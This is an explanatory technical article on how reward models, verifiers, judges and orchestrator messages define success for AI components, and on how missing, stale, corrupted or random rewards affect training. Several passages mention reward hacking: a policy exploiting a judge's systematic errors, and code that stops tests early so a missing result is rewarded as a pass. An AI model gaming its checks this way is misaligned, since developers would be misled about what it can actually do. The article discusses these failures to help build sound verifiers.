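# What happens to an AI component's objective when its upstream definition of success disappears

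## How does one AI component take its goal from another?

In many AI systems, one component often defines what counts as success for another. During training, a scoring model may grade a language model's answers, and the training process then adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make highly graded answers more likely. In a running product, one model may write the task that a second model carries out, and a third may decide whether the result goes to the user. The upstream component is the one that defines, scores or weights the goal, and the downstream component is the one that works toward it. The specification is the score, instruction or verdict that passes between them.

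Specifications can fail in ordinary ways, such as when a scoring service goes offline or a test suite accepts broken code. The effect on the downstream component depends heavily on how the specification reaches it. A model whose training has ended can lose its scoring model without any change in behavior, while an agent that reads its task from a message may change its behavior with the next message.

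### A coding assistant and the components around it

A coding assistant is a language model that receives a request such as "fix the login bug" and then reads files, edits them and runs commands. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, the assistant is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or answer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such assistant, made by Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor. At each step, Composer 2 samples an action from probabilities that depend on the prompt and everything that has happened since. The whole sequence of actions is called a rollout. Training repeatedly samples a problem, runs a group of rollouts on it, and updates the weights according to the quality of the solutions.

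Suppose the assistant's reward comes from two upstream components, a set of unit tests and a style judge. The unit tests are small programs that run the new code and return 1 if it behaves correctly and 0 if it does not. Cursor's reward is similarly centered on correctness, with auxiliary rewards for coding style, communication and sensible tool use. For example, the model loses reward for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor also adds rewards during training, so the upstream definition of success can change within a single run. Its staff saw the model begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, which is the kind of behavior that prompts them to add a reward.

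Unit tests are a kind of verifier, which is any automatic check that returns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers compare a final answer with an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the response, as unit tests do. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference.

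A judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves outputs, usually because a prompt instructs it to. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a widely used prompt that instructs the model to name the better of two answers and to ignore their order and length. A reward model also scores outputs, but it learns to do so from human preferences. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores. A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

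Once trained, the assistant works under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and instructs other agents. In a code review example from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the orchestrator sends the security, test-coverage and style checks to separate subagents, then merges their reports. Each subagent works in its own context window, the text a model can take in at once. Unless a subagent has another source, its only information about the user's purpose is what the orchestrator included in its message.

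### Three kinds of dependence

The tests and the style judge acted on the assistant by changing its weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives pseudocode for the procedure, which takes an initial policy, reward models and a set of prompts and outputs only a policy. The reward model runs after each batch of answers and before each update. When the finished assistant later handles a request, it uses its weights and the input text and never calls the reward model. If the weights are frozen, deleting the reward model would not change the probability of any answer.

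"Goal" is a loose word for the dispositions that training produces in a model's weights. These dispositions may only partly match the tests. The condition of the reward model doesn't affect the weights while they are frozen, but it matters again at every update if the developer resumes training.

The assistant receives an instruction as an input. In sample code from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, the message to a coding agent describes the task only with the word "Implement" and a list of requirements. A policy gives answer y the probability π(y | x) when its input is x, and the instruction is part of x. Changing the instruction can therefore change the probabilities at the next word the model produces, without any training. The input can also include a weight vector, a list of numbers that sets how much each objective counts, such as 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style. A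 preference-conditioned policy adjusts its behavior to these weights. Earlier training determined how such a policy responds to each instruction or weight vector.

A verdict can also change what a system does without changing the policy or its input. The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, which Sriraman and Block (2026) define in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* as sampling N candidate answers from a model and selecting the one that a reward model scores highest. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a developer who has a reward model can use it to rank outputs in this way instead of training with reinforcement learning.

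The selector can greatly change how often a system delivers a working solution, even when the assistant's policy stays the same. Suppose the assistant solves a given problem in 30% of attempts and makes four independent attempts. A selector that always picks a working solution when there is one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Without a selector, if the system delivers the first attempt, the rate falls to 30%. If the selector's sign is reversed, so that it picks a failure whenever there is one, the system delivers a working solution only when all four attempts succeed, which has probability 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

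*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes reward models that help a fixed policy at run time from those that supply the reward for updating it. It also describes a use that spans both categories. A reward model can filter a language model's own reasoning, and developers then train on what passes the filter, so the reward model's judgments shape the trained model's weights.

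A component can also play more than one role. In Anthropic's sample code, a second agent runs the test suite on the coding agent's work. If everything passes, the program returns the code. Otherwise, it adds the list of problems to the requirements and the coding agent tries again, up to three attempts in total. The pass-or-fail verdict selects which code is returned, and the list of problems is an input to the next attempt. If the same checker had also supplied rewards during training, removing it would break the selection and the feedback but leave the trained habits in place.

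### Missing, stale and corrupted specifications

A specification is missing if it does not arrive, stale if it arrives but no longer fits the situation, and corrupted if it arrives but is wrong. For a goal trained into the weights, these failures matter only during training.

| | Missing | Stale | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal trained into the weights | The style judge times out and returns no score for a batch of rollouts | The reward model learned from an earlier policy's answers and ranks the current ones badly | The unit tests pass a broken program, and the update makes such programs more likely |
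| Goal read as an input | The orchestrator's message never reaches the assistant | The message describes a feature that the user has since cancelled | The message names the wrong file |
| Verdict that selects among outputs | The reviewer is offline, and the system ships the first candidate | The reviewer applies a style guide that the company has replaced | The reviewer approves code that crashes |

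In practice, a reward model can become outdated as the policy it supervises changes, even if nothing inside the reward model breaks. *DeepSeekMath* notes that as training proceeds, the old reward model may no longer be sufficient to supervise the current policy. Its remedy is to keep training the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in.

A corrupted reward can be a false positive, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false negative, which rejects a right one, as when a checker that compares text treats "0.5" as different from "1/2". Gupta and Joshi also separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer or the prompt. A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error, for example by producing a phrase that a judge wrongly accepts, but it can't learn to trigger random errors because they don't depend on its output.

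Which of the three labels applies can change from one component in a chain to the next. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will "rubber-stamp" whatever it receives. The verifier is missing its criteria, while the generator receives an unreliable verdict, so the generator's specification is corrupted. A missing specification can also go unnoticed. Anthropic points out that when a router passes events between agents, a dropped event doesn't cause a crash, and the work does not happen.

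### How a reward becomes an update

For the goal trained into the weights, two formulas describe what the upstream component contributes. The first gives the advantage in GRPO, which measures how much better one answer scored than the others sampled for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, mean is the average reward in its group, std is the group's standard deviation (the typical distance of a reward from that average), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. When the reward is for the whole answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage.

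Let the assistant write four solutions to one problem, of which only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 if one divides by the number of answers, so with a negligible ε the passing solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. Some software divides by one less than the number of answers, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. (The second convention explains a figure in the course documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models: eight answers, four of them correct, with a standard deviation of 0.53 where the first convention gives 0.5.)

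If all four solutions pass, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the tests contribute nothing to the update. Suppose the style judge then adds small bonuses of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. The total rewards are 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Dividing by that standard deviation turns a 0.01 lead over the mean into an advantage of 1.41, nearly as large as the one that the only working solution earned above. The style judge alone now determines the direction of the update. Cursor says it leaves out the division because small behavioral differences get "massively upweighted" in a group where every rollout is equally correct. Without the division, the same lead yields an advantage of 0.01.

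Adding a constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages. With the division in place, doubling every reward doesn't change them either, apart from the tiny effect of ε. The upstream component therefore passes down a comparison among answers, and an upstream failure harms training to the extent that it distorts or erases that comparison.

### What the KL penalty holds in place

The second formula concerns where training ends up. Many training methods include a cost for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

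expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model, and averages. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of disagreement.

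This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, the probability of each answer y to prompt x is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls the result a "reward-tilted reference".

Suppose the reference model gives four solutions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last passes the tests, earning a reward of 1. With β = 1, the exponential multiplies its 0.1 by 2.72, which gives it a probability of 23% after rescaling. That probability is 45% with β = 0.5 and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. The three failing solutions become less likely but stay in the reference model's ratio of 4 to 3 to 2, because they all get the same reward. A solution with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever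 its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues also state that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change this optimum. The addition multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling then removes. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the optimum is the reference model itself.

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it rescales the reward by a different amount for each prompt, so its target is not exactly this optimum. GRPO also puts the KL term directly in the training loss, outside the advantage, so training can still pull the model toward the reference model when all of a group's advantages are zero.

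Not every training recipe includes that pull. Cursor uses a KL penalty, but Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from the training of tool-using agents, with GLM-5 and recent Kimi models omitting it. Lambert worked on the recipe for a terminal agent called TMax, in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. According to Lambert, training on a policy's own samples still favors solutions close to the starting model. But with β at zero, no term in the objective draws the policy back to the reference model when the reward stops distinguishing among answers.

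## What does training do when the reward carries no information?

A reward carries no information when it does not depend on the answer. It may be the same for every answer, as when a broken checker records every result as zero, or it may vary at random. Training keeps running in both cases because GRPO requires only a number for each answer. A random reward keeps changing the policy, but when the reward is constant, only the other terms in the loss can change it.

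### When every answer earns the same reward

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, whatever its value, every advantage is zero, as in the earlier example where all four solutions passed the tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write one training step as

π_new(a) = π_old(a) × exp(η × A(a)) / Z

where a is a possible next token, η is the step size, A(a) is the advantage that the sampled answers give to that token, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When every advantage is zero, every exponential is 1 and the new policy equals the old one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, checked this case in training. They gave every answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model in Alibaba's Qwen family, a reward of zero, and its accuracy did not change.

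Any other term in the loss still affects the weights. In the earlier example with four solutions and β = 0.5, a reward of 1 raised the probability of the only working solution from 10% to 45%, where the effects of the reward and the KL penalty cancel. If the tests then begin to return the same result for every solution, only the KL penalty still has an effect. The probability falls back toward 10%, quickly at first and more slowly as the policy nears the reference model. How much of the earlier gain is lost depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. A developer would see a flat reward and a shrinking KL divergence in the training logs.

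Without a KL term, the policy stays roughly where it is, though its weights can still change. Adam, a widely used optimizer, averages recent gradients, so it keeps moving the weights for a few steps after the gradient vanishes. Weight decay, a common setting, also continues to shrink all the weights slightly at every step.

### How often judges tie a whole group

In practice, the reward is usually uninformative for only some prompts. A model may always solve an easy problem and never solve a hard one, so groups of answers with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out these groups.

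A judge can also give the same reward to answers that differ in quality. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on medical and scientific questions, sampling a group of eight answers to each question. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. In the default procedure, the judge considered one criterion at a time and wrote a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict. Over the first 80 training steps, all eight answers received the same reward in 2.6% to 8.4% of groups, depending on the model, the judge and the subject.

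Changing the judge's instructions could raise that share severalfold. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers from Qwen3-1.7B, it tied 6.2% of groups if it wrote a critique first and 38.8% if it gave only a verdict. A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tied 2.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's science groups when it judged the criteria one at a time and 33.8% when it judged them all in one call. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied groups than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings.

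More ties did not always produce a worse policy. The model trained on verdicts alone, with 38.8% of its groups tied, scored 0.323 on held-out medical questions, compared with 0.321 for the model whose judge wrote critiques first. In the science case with 33.8% ties, the score on held-out questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494, but judging all the criteria at once also made that judge more lenient, so the ties may not explain the drop. A tied group wastes the computation spent on its answers, but its reward does not push the policy in a wrong direction, and the model can still learn from the remaining groups if their rewards are sound.

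### When the reward is a coin flip

Suppose a coin flip decides the reward of each answer. The advantages in a group sum to zero, because each one measures a distance from the group's mean. Since the coin flips don't depend on the answers, every answer has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero. The expected update is then zero too, since it weights each answer's gradient by its advantage. This holds even if the model is usually right because, as Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalized ones.

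Individual updates are still nonzero. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the update favors the first and last answers. The opposite rewards would have favored the other two. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 16 answers per group, the average size of an advantage is 0.97, which is comparable to its size under a useful reward, so the policy takes full-sized steps in random directions.

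Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards greatly improved its accuracy, though one would expect no change or a decline. They trained the model with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it had initially solved 49.4%. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with true rewards, 21.4 with rewards assigned by coin flip, and 24.1 when only answers that matched a wrong label were rewarded.

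The probability of a random reward affected how quickly accuracy improved more than how much it improved. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At a probability of 0.001, with 16 answers per group, fewer than 2% of groups contain any rewarded answer. But dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a lone rewarded answer an advantage of 3.9, so rare random rewards still cause large updates.

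Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference between these models and the Qwen math model to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

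To test whether the habit itself mattered, the researchers made untrained models begin each answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 15 points, while that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 21.6. Random training could thus help the Qwen model by making it more consistent in something it already did well. But random updates should, on average, favor no particular behavior, so it is still unclear why they would strengthen this habit.

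### Clipping as the source of a push

One possible source is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, which often makes several updates from the same batch of answers. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved too far from 1, clipping blocks updates that would move it further. With the common limit of 0.2, a positive advantage no longer raises a token's probability when the ratio is above 1.2, and a negative advantage no longer lowers it when the ratio is below 0.8. Updates that move the probability back toward its old value still apply.

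Under a coin-flip reward, upward and downward pushes on a token balance as long as the ratio of its new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, which holds a token near its old probability if it can reach both limits. A token with a probability of 0.5 can, since its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which can't reach its upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. Only the lower limit can take effect, so the net push on this token is upward. Clipping therefore tends to make the model's most confident choices more confident.

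Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They turned it off in the code in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers produced a single update, which keeps every ratio at 1. None of the three gave a robust improvement, although accuracy could rise or fall by chance in individual runs. They left the exact mechanism open in June 2025 but gave clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

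### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues offer a different account of what the training amplifies. They suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems and their solutions. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none of the problems word for word.

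Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. They conclude that training with random rewards on MATH-500 makes the model retrieve memorized answers. Their explanation also relies on clipping, which strengthens those answers because the model already gives them high probability. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and they differ mainly over whether clipping strengthens a method of reasoning or memorized test answers.

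Part of the gain may also come from how the test presents its questions. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the score the model had already reached without that format.

### Does a stronger model gain more?

Chen and colleagues dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

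That calculation is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update has no consistent direction, so its effects partly cancel, while a small bias in one direction accumulates. In a simple random walk, the total effect of the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would match the noise's total effect after about 17², or 289, steps. The training runs lasted about that long, so the bound alone can't rule out clipping as the cause of the improvement. The runs that improved without clipping show that it isn't necessary, though Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs suggest that such improvements depend on luck.

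Chen and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on the model's strength. A model that usually answers correctly produces few wrong answers that could be randomly rewarded, so training with random rewards should harm it less. As evidence, they report gains for a Llama model trained on outputs from the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded and performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it may have seen the test problems too.

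The result for the small Qwen model suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. The Llama result is less informative, because Chen and colleagues report that both its base model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their mathematical argument also doesn't identify anything that would make the model better. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random labels destroy on average n(G − n)/G of advantage, which is all the advantage the correct answers would have received under true rewards. The formula can explain why training is steadier when nearly every answer is right, since there is less advantage to lose.

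### The same coin flips, given to two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, using newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. At the end of the main training phase, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. True rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. A slightly later version, saved early in a phase with more selective data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. The model couldn't have memorized these new problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

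The eight runs behind that average differed widely. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across twelve versions from that later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw so little improvement in OLMo2, although they also used a different test.

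In another experiment, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it produces. They stored a set of answers, assigned each a random reward, and trained both the earlier and the later version of the model on the same answers and rewards. They ran this 16 times with answers from each version.

| Source of the stored answers | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
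|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Better answers helped both versions, as Chen and colleagues' account would predict. But the later version gained more from either set of answers, even though the coin had rewarded exactly the same mistakes for both. The accuracy of the sampled answers therefore can't fully explain the difference, and something about the model's state must also affect how it responds to a meaningless update.

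The prompt matters as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Random-reward training on these prompts raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% for one version of the model. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. The instruction apparently still elicited mathematical behavior, which the random updates then strengthened.

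These experiments do not isolate the effect of clipping, which may still contribute, and memorization remains a good explanation for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. But under all of these explanations, the improvement depends on something the model learned before training with random rewards began. Rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a verifier works. The highest scores also overstate what a developer could obtain with a broken verifier, because the developer would need a working one to identify the lucky runs.

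### What happens to an old skill under new training

A skill can also lose its reward while training continues on something else. For instance, the coding assistant might stop receiving style scores but keep learning from unit tests. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how a trained ability fades when new data no longer include it. They first trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar that offered several interchangeable ways to expand each symbol. They then continued training on sequences that used only half of those options, without penalizing the others.

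The models soon stopped producing the missing options but could still interpret them. When a missing option appeared earlier in a sequence, the model's internal state stayed almost the same as for an equivalent option still in the data, and its predictions stayed accurate. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The two declines also depended differently on the learning rate η. The behavior changed because of a steady push, which moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt after t steps. The internal representation was lost to accumulated noise, which moves them a distance proportional to η√t. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the behavior and 1/η² for the representation.

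Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that learned English and French and was then trained only on English. It largely stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to break down only after about 100. If French returned to the training data before that breakdown, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning it afterward was much harder.

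A pull toward the original weights slowed or prevented the loss of the representations, while strong weight decay made it happen sooner. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning similarly pulls the model toward a reference model, but it acts on outputs rather than weights. It can help preserve a skill the reference model already had, but it works against a skill learned during reinforcement learning, because the reference model lacks that skill.

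This evidence comes mainly from small transformers and from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example text. Tests on code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the same separation only in limited cases. Luo and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where the early decline could be slower. Supervised training on English text raises the probability of English at every step, which directly makes French less likely. In reinforcement learning, once a style reward disappears, the unit tests discourage the old style only if it affects whether the code passes.

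## Is a missing reward the same as a reward of zero?

When a check times out or a grading server crashes, an answer may get no score, and the developer has to decide what to do with it. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the easiest choice, entering a zero, marks the answer as wrong even though nobody has established that it is.

Monitored Markov decision processes are a mathematical model that distinguishes a missing reward from a reward of zero. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the environment generates a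 reward at every step, and that the agent's goal is to maximize the total, including the rewards it never sees. The paper's example is a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

The monitor function describes what the agent sees:

r̂ = f(r, s, a)

Here r is the true reward, s is the state of the monitor (such as whether a sensor is on), and a is any action the agent takes toward the monitor, such as asking for feedback. The output r̂ is either a number or ⊥, which means "unobserved". Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, so it either reveals r exactly or returns ⊥. This rules out a monitor that always returns 0. A grading system that records timeouts as zeros breaks the same assumption, so the specification is corrupted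 rather than just missing.

### Assuming the worst about hidden rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by optimism. They assume that an untried action is valuable, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is lower than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show how this fails when rewards are hidden. Their agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent takes the small coin because it is nearer and sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and keeps taking that coin. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, since the reward counts even when the agent can't see it, but the agent has to push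 the button at least once to find this out.

The coin problem is solvable because the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances. Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem unsolvable if even one reward always stays hidden, because no amount of experience can then guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. They consider such problems realistic, since sensors may cover only part of an environment and a human supervisor may never be available in the evening.

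One pessimistic standard for permanently hidden rewards considers all the tasks that the agent could not tell apart, which differ only in those rewards. The worst of these tasks gives every hidden reward its lowest possible value, and the best policy for that task is called minimax-optimal. Suppose an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which is either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the treasure is there. When no reward is permanently hidden, the minimax-optimal policy is the same as the optimal policy.

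Their algorithm estimates the reward of an action in a given state as

- the average observed reward + β/√N, if the agent has observed the reward N times
- the lowest possible reward, if it has never observed it

where β sets the size of an exploration bonus that shrinks with experience. The full formula adds similar bonuses for uncertainty about the monitor's own rewards and about where actions lead. Pessimism creates a new difficulty, because it also discourages the agent from trying actions whose rewards it could observe but hasn't yet. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes in which the agent earns a bonus for revealing new rewards. The bonus includes an upper bound on the probability that another attempt will succeed. After n failed attempts, this bound is 1 − exp(−c/n), where c sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, it falls from 63% after 3 attempts to 3% after 100, so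 the agent gradually gives up on a reward that never appears.

Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small grid world where treasure gave a reward of 1, gold 0.1 and a snake −10. Several other cells also gave a reward of −10, but the agent never saw it. The earlier algorithm of Parisi and colleagues kept visiting those cells because it had started with random estimates of their value and nothing corrected them. The new algorithm learned to avoid them and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time that it was on. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of training steps needed by about 30%. The new algorithm did better than the earlier one in 43 of 48 benchmark environments and about equally well in the other 5.

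Pessimism had an advantage in the grid world because the hidden cells were as bad as the algorithm assumed. If those cells had held high rewards, the same policy would have missed them. The older algorithm's failure also depended on its random starting estimates. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually reach the minimax-optimal policy if it started with pessimistic estimates. Their own method counts visits to each state, which restricts it to problems with a manageable number of states.

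Whether zero is a pessimistic value depends on the reward scale. In the grid world, treating hidden rewards as zero would have made cells that deduct 10 points look as safe as empty ones. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, scoring a timeout as zero assumes the worst possible result. But the argument for pessimism applies to rewards that the agent can never observe, and a timed-out test may well return a result if the developer runs it again.

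### Zero, discarded or predicted

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three ways of handling unobserved rewards. They simulated a robot that earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. At each step, the robot could ask for monitoring, which revealed the reward but took away 0.2 points. The first agent treated an unobserved reward as zero, the second learned only from steps with an observed reward, and the third trained a model to predict unobserved rewards.

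The first version learned to ask for monitoring at every step. It assigned a value of 0 to watering a dry plant without monitoring and 0.8 to watering it with monitoring. The true values were 1 and 0.8, so it did worse by asking. The second version asked for monitoring only when it watered, which was still worse than the best policy. The version with the reward model soon stopped asking and kept watering correctly.

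The reward model also worked when monitoring covered only the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since nothing the robot observes can prove that watering plants on the right is good. The model predicted similar rewards for similar plants, and the robot watered both halves about equally well. But when the researchers placed cacti only in the unmonitored half and set a one-point penalty for watering them, the robot watered the cacti at a similar rate to the plants.

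Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this problem with a more selective form of pessimism. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, then repeatedly drew ten and optimized the policy for whichever one or five of the ten gave it the lowest scores. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for new ones, so the policy becomes cautious mainly where there is little evidence. In a test with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, the robot watered the new type it had favored about a fifth as often as before, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more.

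### Eight answers and two timeouts

In language-model training, the monitor is the software that runs the checks. Suppose the coding assistant writes eight solutions to one problem. Four are correct, but the tests time out on two of those four. If the test server had worked, GRPO would have given each correct solution an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The table shows the effects of five ways of handling the timeouts.

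| Treatment of the two timeouts | Correct, scored | Wrong | Correct, timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Record them as −1 and treat that as a reward | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Fill in the average of the other six | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Score them as 0, then leave them out of the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Remove them before computing the advantages | +1.41 | −0.71 | No update |

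If the timeouts count as zeros, only a quarter of the answers appear to succeed, as in the earlier GRPO example, and the update makes the two timed-out solutions less likely, just as it does the wrong ones. Removing the timeouts first, which is called masking, leaves two successes among six answers, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.471.

In the third row, the timed-out solutions get an advantage of zero, but they still affect the other solutions. Adding two values at the mean lowers the standard deviation, and dividing by this smaller number inflates the other advantages. In the fourth row, the timed-out solutions receive no update, but their zeros still lower the mean that the trainer compares the other solutions against.

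### Bad answers and broken checks

Finding out why a verdict is missing is harder. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the training of iCoder-27B, a model that designs computer hardware and writes programs for graphics processors. An AI agent ran most of the development under rules and procedures that human experts had written. Each hardware design went through a test bench, a program that simulates the circuit and should report whether it works. A test bench could exit without reporting a result. The reward code treated the absence of a failure message as success, so it rewarded designs whose tests had stopped early.

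The agent changed the rule so that only an explicit pass earns a reward of 1. Engineers call this failing closed, which means treating an outcome as a failure unless there is positive evidence of success. The rule matters most when the answer itself can stop the check from reporting a result, for example with code that ends the program before the tests finish. If a missing result counts as a pass, training will reinforce such code.

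Yang and colleagues also found checks that failed before they ever reached the design. In one case the test bench tried to open an input file that didn't exist, and in another the installed simulator supported a different version of the hardware language. Scoring these events as zero would penalize whichever type of task had the faulty setup, and a developer could mistake the fault for a lack of ability. The software now retries the check and, if there is still no verdict, records −1. The trainer recognizes −1 as a missing verdict and masks the answer. (Its formula divides by one less than the number of valid answers, so the last row of the table would read +1.29 and −0.65.)

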